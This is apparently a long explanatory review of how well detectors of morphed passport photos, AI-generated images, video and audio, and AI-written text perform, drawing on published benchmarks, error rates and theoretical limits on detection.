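Suppose the office adds the database search, with its 83% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, to the detector in the example, and acts only if both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, and the office catches 60 morphs with 10 false alarms. But if the detector also flags everyone the search wrongly flags, 1,000 false alarms remain, even though each check has the same error rates as before.

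False alarms from different checks will probably overlap somewhat, but not completely. If an honest applicant's face has changed a lot in ten years, every check that compares it with an old photo is more likely to raise an alarm.

The detector and the search can also miss the same morphs. If the office acts on an alarm from either check, about 5 of the 100 morphs would get through if the checks' errors were independent, but 17 would get through if the detector missed every morph that the search missed. Such shared misses could easily happen with morphs of lookalikes.

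The two checks that need an applicant's earlier photos can't run for a first-time applicant. The search can help only if the second person is on file. Otherwise, only the single-image detector is left, and it is weak against unfamiliar tools.

Checks that don't use the photo, such as fingerprints, are more likely to fail on different people than the detector does. Information about the journey can help in the same way. Ricardo Neisse of the EU border agency Frontex argued that seemingly high error rates may be acceptable if guards combine the detector with other signs of risk, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks*. Suppose guards used such signs to pick out 10,000 travellers, 50 of whom had morphed passports. The detector would catch 36 of the 50 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would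 be correct.

### How well people spot morphs

Much of this work depends on people who can recognise a morph. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people from a university psychology department to play passport officers and compare a face with a passport photo. Nobody had told them about morphs, and they accepted 68% of those made equally from two faces. Another 42 people first saw examples and learned to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. They accepted only 21% of these morphs, but individual detection rates ranged from 14% to 100%.

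In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out morphed photos without a comparison photo. Before any guidance, participants picked out 48% of the morphs and wrongly picked about 25% of the genuine photos. After receiving tips, one group found 71% of the morphs, and another that also practised with feedback found 79%. Both groups wrongly picked 7% of the genuine photos.

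If officers did as well as the trained group on the 10,071 alarms in the example, they would correctly flag 57 of the 72 morphs and dismiss all but 700 of the false alarms. About one in 13 of the cases they flagged would be a morph.

Morphs made by real attackers may be much harder to spot. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, point out that nobody had retouched the morphs in those experiments, and that the tips described flaws an attacker could easily remove. They repeated the 2018 experiment with morphs cleaned up in Photoshop, and training made no difference. When participants chose between one morph and one genuine photo, they were right 51% of the time, even though they learned the correct answer after each choice.

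Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested examiners from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees, on carefully retouched morphs. They had 469 observers judge pairs of photos and 410 judge single photos. The observers missed many of the morphs and were less accurate than the four detection algorithms in the study.

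Researchers disagree about how much training helps. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025) reports that training reduces error rates significantly. But David Robertson, who led the 2017 and 2018 studies, told a workshop in May 2026 that making people aware of morphs had improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update. The quality of the morphs may explain much of the disagreement.

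Robertson recommends choosing officers who are super-recognisers, meaning people with an exceptional talent for recognising unfamiliar faces. His 2017 results support this only modestly. People who were good at noticing that two photos showed different people tended to spot more morphs (a correlation of 0.36), but overall face-matching ability was not clearly linked to spotting morphs.

Morphs were far more common in all these experiments than they are likely to be in an office. Half the photos in the 2018 study were morphs, compared with one in 140 alarms in the example. At NIST's 2022 conference, Una Kelly suggested that examiners would probably make more errors if they knew morphs were so rare. An office could check how often its reviewers miss morphs by occasionally adding known ones to their work.

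### Taking the photo in the office

An agency can avoid most of these problems by taking the photo itself, which NIST considers more effective than trying to detect morphs later. Germany has required secure digital photos for passport applications since May 2025. Its state-owned printer, Bundesdruckerei, has installed a device called PointID at about 5,500 locations, according to Biometric Update. The device records a one-second video, chooses the best of up to 30 images and checks for attempts to fool the camera. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency certifies such devices.

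The system requires staff time and space as well as money. Staff must be able to see the devices at all times, so many municipalities couldn't put them in the lobbies and waiting rooms where they had space. Applicants may also have to travel further. Ngan and Grother suggest using certified photographers at town halls or post offices to shorten these journeys, provided the photographers are trained and vetted and send the photos directly to the agency.

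In August 2025, German offices took only about half of the photos on site. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. Each of these routes needs its own protection, since a dishonest photographer could submit a morph. At an unattended booth, somebody could hold up a tablet showing a morph, and the booth would have to detect this.

Germany's rules also can't keep morphs out of the foreign passports that travelers present at its borders. German passports issued before the change may contain morphs too, and a ten-year passport issued in April 2025 is valid until 2035.

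Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries where officials take the photos. To do this safely, a gate would have to check the date of issue as well as the country, and the border agency would have to trust the issuing country's procedures. That trust may be hard to establish. Neisse said that Frontex, while building an app for the EU's border entry system, had found even member states reluctant to trust its assessment of photo quality.

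Other identity documents are also a weak point, because a false identity on a poorly protected card can be copied into a passport. A photo taken at the counter shows the person who came to the office, but that person may still be applying in somebody else's name.

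## Detectors of AI-generated images, video and audio

Most detectors of synthetic media have to look for traces of the generator, as single-image morph detectors do. A passport office can insist on taking the photo itself, but a journalist checking a video of an explosion can't go back and film the event, and usually has nothing to compare the video with. Differential morph detectors work because a morph has to contain a second person. A wholly synthetic street scene contains no real person, and a cloned voice imitates only one, so comparing it with that person's real voice would mostly show how good the clone is.

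They also have to deal with far more generators. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 freely available detectors, without retraining them, on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best detector classified 75.0% of the images correctly and the worst 37.5%. A detector's training data affected its accuracy more than its design did. The files are also often in poor condition, because each platform they pass through may shrink and recompress them.

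### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had found online and doubted was real. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and fact-checkers, and some came from posts on X that other users had flagged. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. All the images and videos contain realistic faces.

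Seven people labelled the material by tracing each item to its source and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out anything they couldn't identify as real or fake. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, 7% to 9% changed, mostly between "unknown" and either "real" or "fake". At most 2.1% switched between "real" and "fake", so labelling errors can't explain results close to chance.

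The table shows AUCs for nine open detectors. The last column gives the AUC on 40% of the new material after fine-tuning (further training) on the other 60%.

| Medium | Detector | Developers' own test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
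| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise this as a drop in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video drop calculated from their own table is 41%. These percentages understate the drop because a detector that guesses still has an AUC of 0.5. The image detectors' average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so they lost more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

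As with the European SOTAMD morphs, nearly everything differed from the old test data, including the generators, subjects and compression. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and fine-tuning reduced this gap to 5%, which suggests that unfamiliar generators were one cause of the errors. The audio detectors missed many more fakes with background music, even after fine-tuning. Forgers often add music for other reasons, so they may be evading detectors unintentionally.

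Fine-tuning helped the audio detectors most. But the training and test data came from the same collection and year, so the last column measures how well the detectors work on familiar kinds of fakes, not on fakes from the generators of 2025.

### Commercial detectors on the same files

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, who had not seen the test data. The contracts required them to keep the individual results anonymous, so they published only the best model for each medium. These are the shares of items classified correctly:

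| Medium | Best open detector after fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 86% | 89% |
| Image | 69% | 82% |

The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Given the mix of real and fake images in the collection, it must have wrongly flagged about 1% of the real ones. This is a respectable result on difficult images, but it comes from the best of eight models, picked after the test.

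The audio comparison favours commercial detectors, because some of the labels they were scored against came partly from such detectors. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

For images, the gap to commercial models has since almost closed. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* reports 63% accuracy for UFD, a simple classifier on CLIP features, after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model labeled every image fake, so its accuracy was just the share of fakes in the test. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 81% for a better-tuned version of the same approach, one point below the best commercial model.

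Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from well-chosen training data, but outsiders can't check this. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industry publishes little documentation, and *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that commercial tools also differ in which files they accept or reject. Unless outsiders know what a commercial detector trained on, they can't tell which generators were new to it, so a high score may only reflect familiar generators, as with the University of Bologna's morph detector.

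Deshmukh and colleagues compared 5 commercial services, 24 open detectors and 7 vision-language models (general chatbots that accept pictures). The commercial services had the best median result on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Only 21 of the images were real, so each false alarm raises a detector's false alarm rate by almost five percentage points. Several detectors ranked the images well but had poor default thresholds, a problem *REALIS* also found.

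False alarms can do as much damage as misses, because they give people an excuse to dismiss authentic photos. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photos related to the US-Iran war through five commercial detectors. The detectors mislabeled photos as AI-generated in 13% of the 75 checks, and one detector, ScamAI, was wrong about 6 of the 15. The sample is small, but a false alarm rate near 13% would make a tool unusable for a newsroom that mostly handles real photos.

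### Tests in the order of release

Ordinary tests on unseen generators may train the detector on images from a newer version of the held-out generator. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training detectors on earlier generators and testing them on ones released later.

The benchmark contains 180,000 real photographs and 5,000 images from each of 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. It sorts the generators into nine groups of four by release date. A detector trains on the first group and is tested on the second, then trains on both and is tested on the third, and so on. The benchmark also blurs, resizes, crops, compresses and adds noise to the test images, to imitate what happens when people share them.

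The best of the initial detectors, a fine-tuned version of DINOv2, had an average AUC of 0.94 on the next group of generators and classified 84% of the images correctly. Performance dropped noticeably at two points: sharply when detectors trained on everything up to mid-2022 were first tested on Stable Diffusion, and less so with the group that includes its forerunner, Latent Diffusion. Between these points, new generators were similar enough to old ones for the detectors to keep working. An average over the whole period is therefore a poor guide to performance in the months after a new type of generator appears, when a reliable detector would be most useful.

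Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos looked for the same decline on X in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). They collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that users' notes had identified as AI-generated, and an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions. They tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models on these images without any retraining. The table shows the share of AI-generated images that four of these six systems detected.

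| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 (vision-language model) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (vision-language model) | 61% | 46% |

False alarm rates were high but roughly constant, so a platform that monitored only those rates would not have noticed the decline. RINE flagged 31% of real images over the whole period and caught 39% of fakes in late 2025, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

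Chrysidis and colleagues used keywords and Gemma 3 to label the images, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels. Some of the images that detectors appeared to miss may therefore be real or edited photos. Using Gemma 3 for the labels may also have inflated its score as a detector, though it was given the users' notes only when labelling.

People also do worse on images from newer models. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognised images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for images from models released since 2025.

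### Sharing, scanning and photographing a screen

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested detectors on the same images before and after processing to isolate the effects of sharing and recapture. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through eight services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and X, two to six times each. Separately, they recaptured every original by scanning a printout or by photographing a printout, a screen or a projection.

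They tested 17 detectors after fine-tuning 16 of them on part of the same dataset. The table shows the share of AI-generated images caught, with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, for comparison.

| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 17 | 73% | 48% | 34% |
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
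| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |

SAFE caught more of the original fakes than any other detector but almost none of the shared ones, so results on original files are a poor guide here, as they were for printed morphs. DIRE was unaffected by sharing but nearly useless on fakes photographed from a screen. A newsroom would need to test detectors on both shared files and photographs of screens.

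NIST's early test of printed morphs produced mainly false alarms. In Li and colleagues' study, the detectors mostly missed fakes, while their average false alarm rate was 15% on the originals, 12% after sharing and 15% after recapture. The study reports results only at fixed thresholds, so it's unclear how much a new threshold would help.

The 192 people in the study also struggled, catching 42% of the fakes at first. After seeing a few labelled examples, they caught 56% and misjudged slightly fewer real images. Examples did not help people detect retouched morphs, but the fakes in this study had not been retouched to hide their flaws.

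None of these benchmarks includes an adaptive attacker, so attacks like those of Mavali and colleagues could lower the results further.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 26 image generators from 2025 and 2026. It matched 126,600 generated images with the same number of real ones on similar subjects.

Most of the 15 detectors tested with their published settings performed close to chance. AIDE detected only 0.1% of the new fakes, although it had done very well on scans and screens. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned it on their own images before that test, so the result showed robustness to a new channel but not to new generators. IAPL misclassified 61% of the real images and 61% of the generated ones. Its equal error rate was therefore about 61%, which means its scores were partly reversed, like those of some morph detectors.

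Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images, with examples from all 26 generators. AIDE now caught 88% of the fakes in the rest of the collection and wrongly flagged 14% of the real images. Their new detector, MAFDNet, classified 88.5% of the images correctly. Most of the older designs could evidently detect current fakes once trained on examples of them.

The improvement carried over poorly to DailyBench, another collection of recent images, where MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8% and AIDE's to 52.3%. AIDE still caught 84% of the fakes, but it also flagged 79% of the real images. Retraining had replaced misses with false alarms, and 12 of the 17 retrained detectors flagged more than half of the real images in DailyBench. All the real images in the training data came from a single source, the web collection LAION-Aesthetics. The detectors had probably learned to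 treat images from anywhere else as likely fakes, much like the morph detectors trained on uniform studio portraits.

Detectors can still do well on very recent generators, at least as measured by AUC. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector called FOX and tests it on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Midjourney v7. FOX's average AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for four other detectors trained on the same data.

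*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI-generated crisis videos from nine sources. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the real videos, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging 5% of videos at random would have caught 5% of them.

Averages can again hide reversed scores. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), the AUC of a video classifier called VideoSwin averaged 0.52 across 11 generators but ranged from 0.33 to 0.67. Yet *EA-Swin* (2026) reports that its detector classified 97.4% of videos correctly in tests on generators it had not trained on. That figure comes from the detector's own developers, and the detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had looked just as good in their developers' tests.

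### How much the remedies help

In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues used AI-GenBench to measure several remedies separately. The table gives the average AUC on the next group of generators. The first two rows are averages over four networks.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Train on images compressed up to three times | 0.901 | 0.933 |
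| Go through the training data four times instead of once | 0.901 | 0.937 |
| Replace EfficientNet-B0, a small network, with DINOv2 | 0.888 | 0.946 |
| Add repeated compression and longer training to DINOv2 | 0.946 | 0.974 |

The gain from compression would probably be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers copied the damage from the benchmark's test procedure. Ferrara and colleagues' simulated scans of morphs had a similar advantage. Most of the gain came from making the other kinds of damage milder and more realistic. With those changes and only one round of compression, the AUC was already 0.923. The extra rounds made no clear difference for DINOv2.

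Large pretrained models also help with damaged files. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on features from MetaCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, classified about 72% of Li and colleagues' shared and recaptured images correctly. In the same test, SAFE and another specialised detector, NPR, caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. Fine-tuning the pretrained model can improve detection further. In the first AI-GenBench experiments, DINOv2 had an AUC of 0.88 on the next generators when only the final classifier was trained, and 0.94 when the whole network was trained.

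Training on many generators helps only if somebody keeps adding new ones, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. When Pellegrini and colleagues updated DINOv2 on only each new group of generators, its AUC on older generators was 0.962, compared with 0.993 when they trained it on old and new images together. For the smaller ResNet-50, the AUCs were 0.821 and 0.920. Both models also did worse on future generators when updated on only the new group, so old images are worth keeping even if nobody uses the generators that made them any more.

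A laboratory can retrain a detector without keeping every image from earlier generators. Pellegrini and colleagues kept all the images from the newest group of generators, half of those from the group before it, a third from the one before that, and so on. This took 43% of the computation of full retraining and lowered the average AUC on the next generators by only 0.009. The method still requires images from each new generator, so a detector is weakest just after a new generator is released.

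### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records and watermarks mark a file at its source. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that describes where the file came from. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. A watermark is a faint signal that a generator adds to the picture or sound itself, such as Google's SynthID.

The use of watermarks and provenance records is spreading. According to EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark for material made with its own tools, including ChatGPT. OpenAI's checking tool, released in 2026, looks for both SynthID watermarks and C2PA records, but it accepts only still images and audio. Anyone can ask Google's Gemini whether an image or video contains a SynthID watermark.

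A watermark check looks for a signal chosen by the company behind the generator, so it doesn't rely on predicting what traces a new generator will leave. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the approach depends on voluntary adoption and offers no protection against generators that don't take part. A forger can use one of those generators, so a file without a watermark may be real or AI-generated. A passport office could respond by refusing every photo without a trusted origin, but a newsroom that refused every unmarked video would lose most eyewitness footage.

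Even a positive result can be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Provenance records may be more useful for defending real photographs than for catching fakes. A photographer whose camera signs its files could answer a false alarm like those in NewsGuard's test by showing the record, but a witness with an ordinary phone may have no such record.

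## Detectors of AI-written text

Text carries no sensor noise or compression traces, and it loses its provenance record as soon as somebody copies it into an email or a form. A detector of AI-written text therefore usually has to judge from the choice and order of the words alone.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of one in two and "harpsichord" one in a million. A statistical detector runs the suspect text through a language model and checks how probable the model found each token that actually came next. The usual measure is the log-perplexity,

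−(1/L) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})],

where L is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of a token given the ones before it. A high value means that the text surprised the model. Language models mostly choose words that other language models also find likely, so machine text tends to have a lower value than human text.

A detector that treats surprising text as human can mistake a machine's answer to an odd request for human writing. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Any answer combines words that rarely occur together, so it looks surprising without the request. Binoculars, the detector from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), corrects for this with a second language model. It divides the text's log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising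 one model's next-token predictions are to the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than the log-perplexity alone.

A statistical detector needs no machine text for training, though somebody still has to set its threshold.

### Classifiers trained on examples

The other main approach is to train a classifier on human and machine text. In 2019, OpenAI took RoBERTa, a network already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further to recognise GPT-2's output. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes two commercial detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, as trained classifiers, while a third, GPTZero, relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much this surprise varies across the text.

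Classifiers can learn accidental differences in text as easily as in pictures. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) compared old abstracts from a scientific journal with AI rewrites of them. The originals had straight quotation marks and the rewrites often had curved ones, so a classifier could have separated many of them by punctuation alone. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore converted all the text to plain characters first, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts.

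### The RAID benchmark

*RAID: A Shared Benchmark for Robust Evaluation of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts. It is unrelated to Eddoubi and colleagues' image benchmark of the same name. Eleven language models generated texts in eight subject areas, including recipes and news, with up to four sampling settings. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts. The table shows the share of unaltered machine texts that four of the detectors caught at these thresholds.

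| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% | 79.6% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 66.5% |
| Originality.ai | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 85.0% |

The RoBERTa detector did well only on text from the model it was trained on, much like the University of Bologna's morph detector. GPTZero detected nearly all text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed most text from base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants.

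The subject mattered too. RADAR, another trained detector, caught at least 97% of ChatGPT's text in four subjects and 0.4% of its reviews.

Sampling settings control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The program can always take the most likely token or draw one at random, and it can apply a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. The penalty lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text written with the most likely tokens, but only 0.1% of texts from the Mistral base model with random sampling and a penalty, fewer than random flagging would have caught. The penalty makes the model use less likely words, which Binoculars treats as a sign of a human writer.

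Dugan and colleagues also altered the texts in 11 ways that need no access to the detector. Replacing some letters with lookalike characters made most of the detectors much worse but hardly affected GPTZero. Paraphrasing the texts with another language model made some detectors worse and others better. Dugan and colleagues suspect the paraphrasing sometimes made the text more like the detector's training data.

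The language models in RAID are now several generations old, and the 5% false alarm rate it uses is high for a school or a journal. For these reasons, its results are more useful for understanding how detectors fail than for estimating how often they fail today.

### Commercial detectors and prompted chatbots

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open RoBERTa detector. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human texts, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. An outdated detector can therefore wrongly flag many human texts as well as miss AI-written ones.

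Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 passages that known authors wrote before ChatGPT, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new ones. Some prompts only named a topic, while others asked the model to imitate an author whose work it had been given.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses, plain prompt | Misses, imitation | Misses, imitation of scientific writing |
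|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The results above use the companies' default thresholds. The best recent figures for a fixed false alarm rate come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which asked general chatbots whether a human or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. At a false alarm rate of at most 1%, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 3.9% of the AI-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol 4.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 5.4% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 38%. These miss rates include human texts that an AI had only polished, which are the hardest to catch.

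Pangram 4.1, at its own threshold, missed 3.3% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written ones. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram Labs, but the chatbots' results were similar and held up fairly well on 200 stories from after the models' training ended.

### When a new model comes out

A detector can fail suddenly, which these averages don't show. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had each of 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba condense every abstract to its key points and write a new one from them. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on these texts and set the thresholds to flag 1% of other human-written abstracts.

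A classifier typically caught 99.9% of a model's rewrites when it was trained on that model. Twenty of the 23 models had earlier versions from the same company that a classifier could be trained on. Classifiers trained only on those earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 models, but 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest of the 23. Detection also failed on an older model, as classifiers trained on the latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

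Differences in vocabulary largely explain the pattern. The more two models' word frequencies differed, the less of one model's text a classifier trained on the other detected (rank correlation −0.85). The word frequencies of GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from those of their predecessors. A journal could therefore measure word frequencies in a sample of text from each new model and recheck its detector when they differ sharply from those of earlier models.

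Pangram 3.3.2 had the same weakness. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, although it had caught every passage written from a plain prompt in Epoch AI's test. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram has since retired this version.

Covering all the models at once was also difficult. Flagging a text whenever any of 23 classifiers did caught nearly all the AI-written text, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. That share would have been about 21% if the classifiers' errors had been independent. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them.

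### Thresholds, length and light editing

A threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on one set of texts may give a different rate on another. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of detecting AI-written peer reviews, reports that Binoculars flagged 2.2% of human reviews from the same conference when its threshold was set for 1%. It caught 99.6% of the reviews written by Llama and 54.2% of those written by GPT.

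Statistical detectors are less reliable on short texts because they average over tokens. With a quarter as many tokens, the average varies about twice as much. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts lies 2.33 standard deviations from their mean score. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, and the false alarm rate rises to 12.2%.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found in tests on real text that when Binoculars' threshold was set to flag 5% of 200-token human texts, it flagged 29% of 10-token human texts. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false alarms back to 5% on average, but none of the three statistical detectors tested caught 80% of machine texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

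People also disagree about what a detector should flag. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged about 80% of abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. GPTZero flagged about half of them and missed 38% of all the AI-edited and rewritten abstracts. Flags on light edits are false alarms for a journal that permits AI polishing, but correct for one that bans AI altogether.

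### A limit that applies to every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that repeated paraphrasing sharply reduced detection by every type of detector they tested, usually with only a slight loss of quality. Newer detectors may be harder to evade. According to The Decoder, Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram was mostly robust to a commercial tool for disguising AI text. Neither result shows how well the best possible detector could perform.

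Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit for all detectors, including ones that nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. Take any collection of texts, A, and compare the probability M(A) that a machine's text belongs to it with the probability H(A) that a human's does. TV is the largest difference that any collection gives:

TV = max |M(A) − H(A)|.

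Suppose 60% of machine texts and 10% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and no other set of texts gives a larger difference between the two percentages. The total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is then 0.5. TV is 0 if humans and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are also a collection, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false alarm rate f by at most TV. The curve of catches against false alarms therefore can't rise above f + TV, or above 1. The area under that limit is

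AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, the upper bound on a detector's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the TV is 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best possible detector would catch at most 51% of machine texts at a TV of 0.5 and 11% at a TV of 0.1.

The proof doesn't establish how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved, but their evidence came from artificial three-token sequences and from GPT-2 with its vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. Later results suggest otherwise for ordinary chatbot text. One classifier catches 99.9% of a model's rewrites at a 1% false alarm rate, which means TV is at least about 0.99 for those texts.

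*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that training a model as an assistant consistently made its text easier to detect. A watermark deliberately increases the statistical difference between AI and human text (total variation distance) by making the model prefer certain words in a hidden pattern. Paraphrasing can weaken the watermark.

### More text from the same writer

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit looks much less severe when an examiner has a longer text or several samples. Small differences add up. Suppose some feature appears in 55% of a machine's posts and 45% of human posts, so that TV is 0.1 for a single post. An examiner flags an account if most of its posts have the feature:

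| Posts examined | Machine accounts caught | Human accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 501 | 99% | 1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI-written text is above zero, enough independent samples can bring the best possible detector's AUC as close to 1 as desired. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many.

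A social media company investigating a suspected bot may have thousands of its posts, but a teacher often has only one essay and an editor has one manuscript. A long manuscript does contain more evidence than its abstract. Combining samples helps only if they come from the same source. If a student wrote most of their essays and had a chatbot write one, testing them all together hides the evidence that one was generated.

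The assumption that posts are independent is a bigger problem for human writers. The calculation treats each human post as an independent sample of everything people write, but one person's posts share that person's habits. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier work in which detectors flagged non-native English writers more often. If someone's normal style resembles a machine's, checking more of their posts makes a false accusation look better supported.

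### Missing signal and unlearned signal

A detector may fail because the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is so small that the limit prevents any detector from doing well. It may also fail because the texts differ clearly in ways it never learned. More training can help only in the second case.

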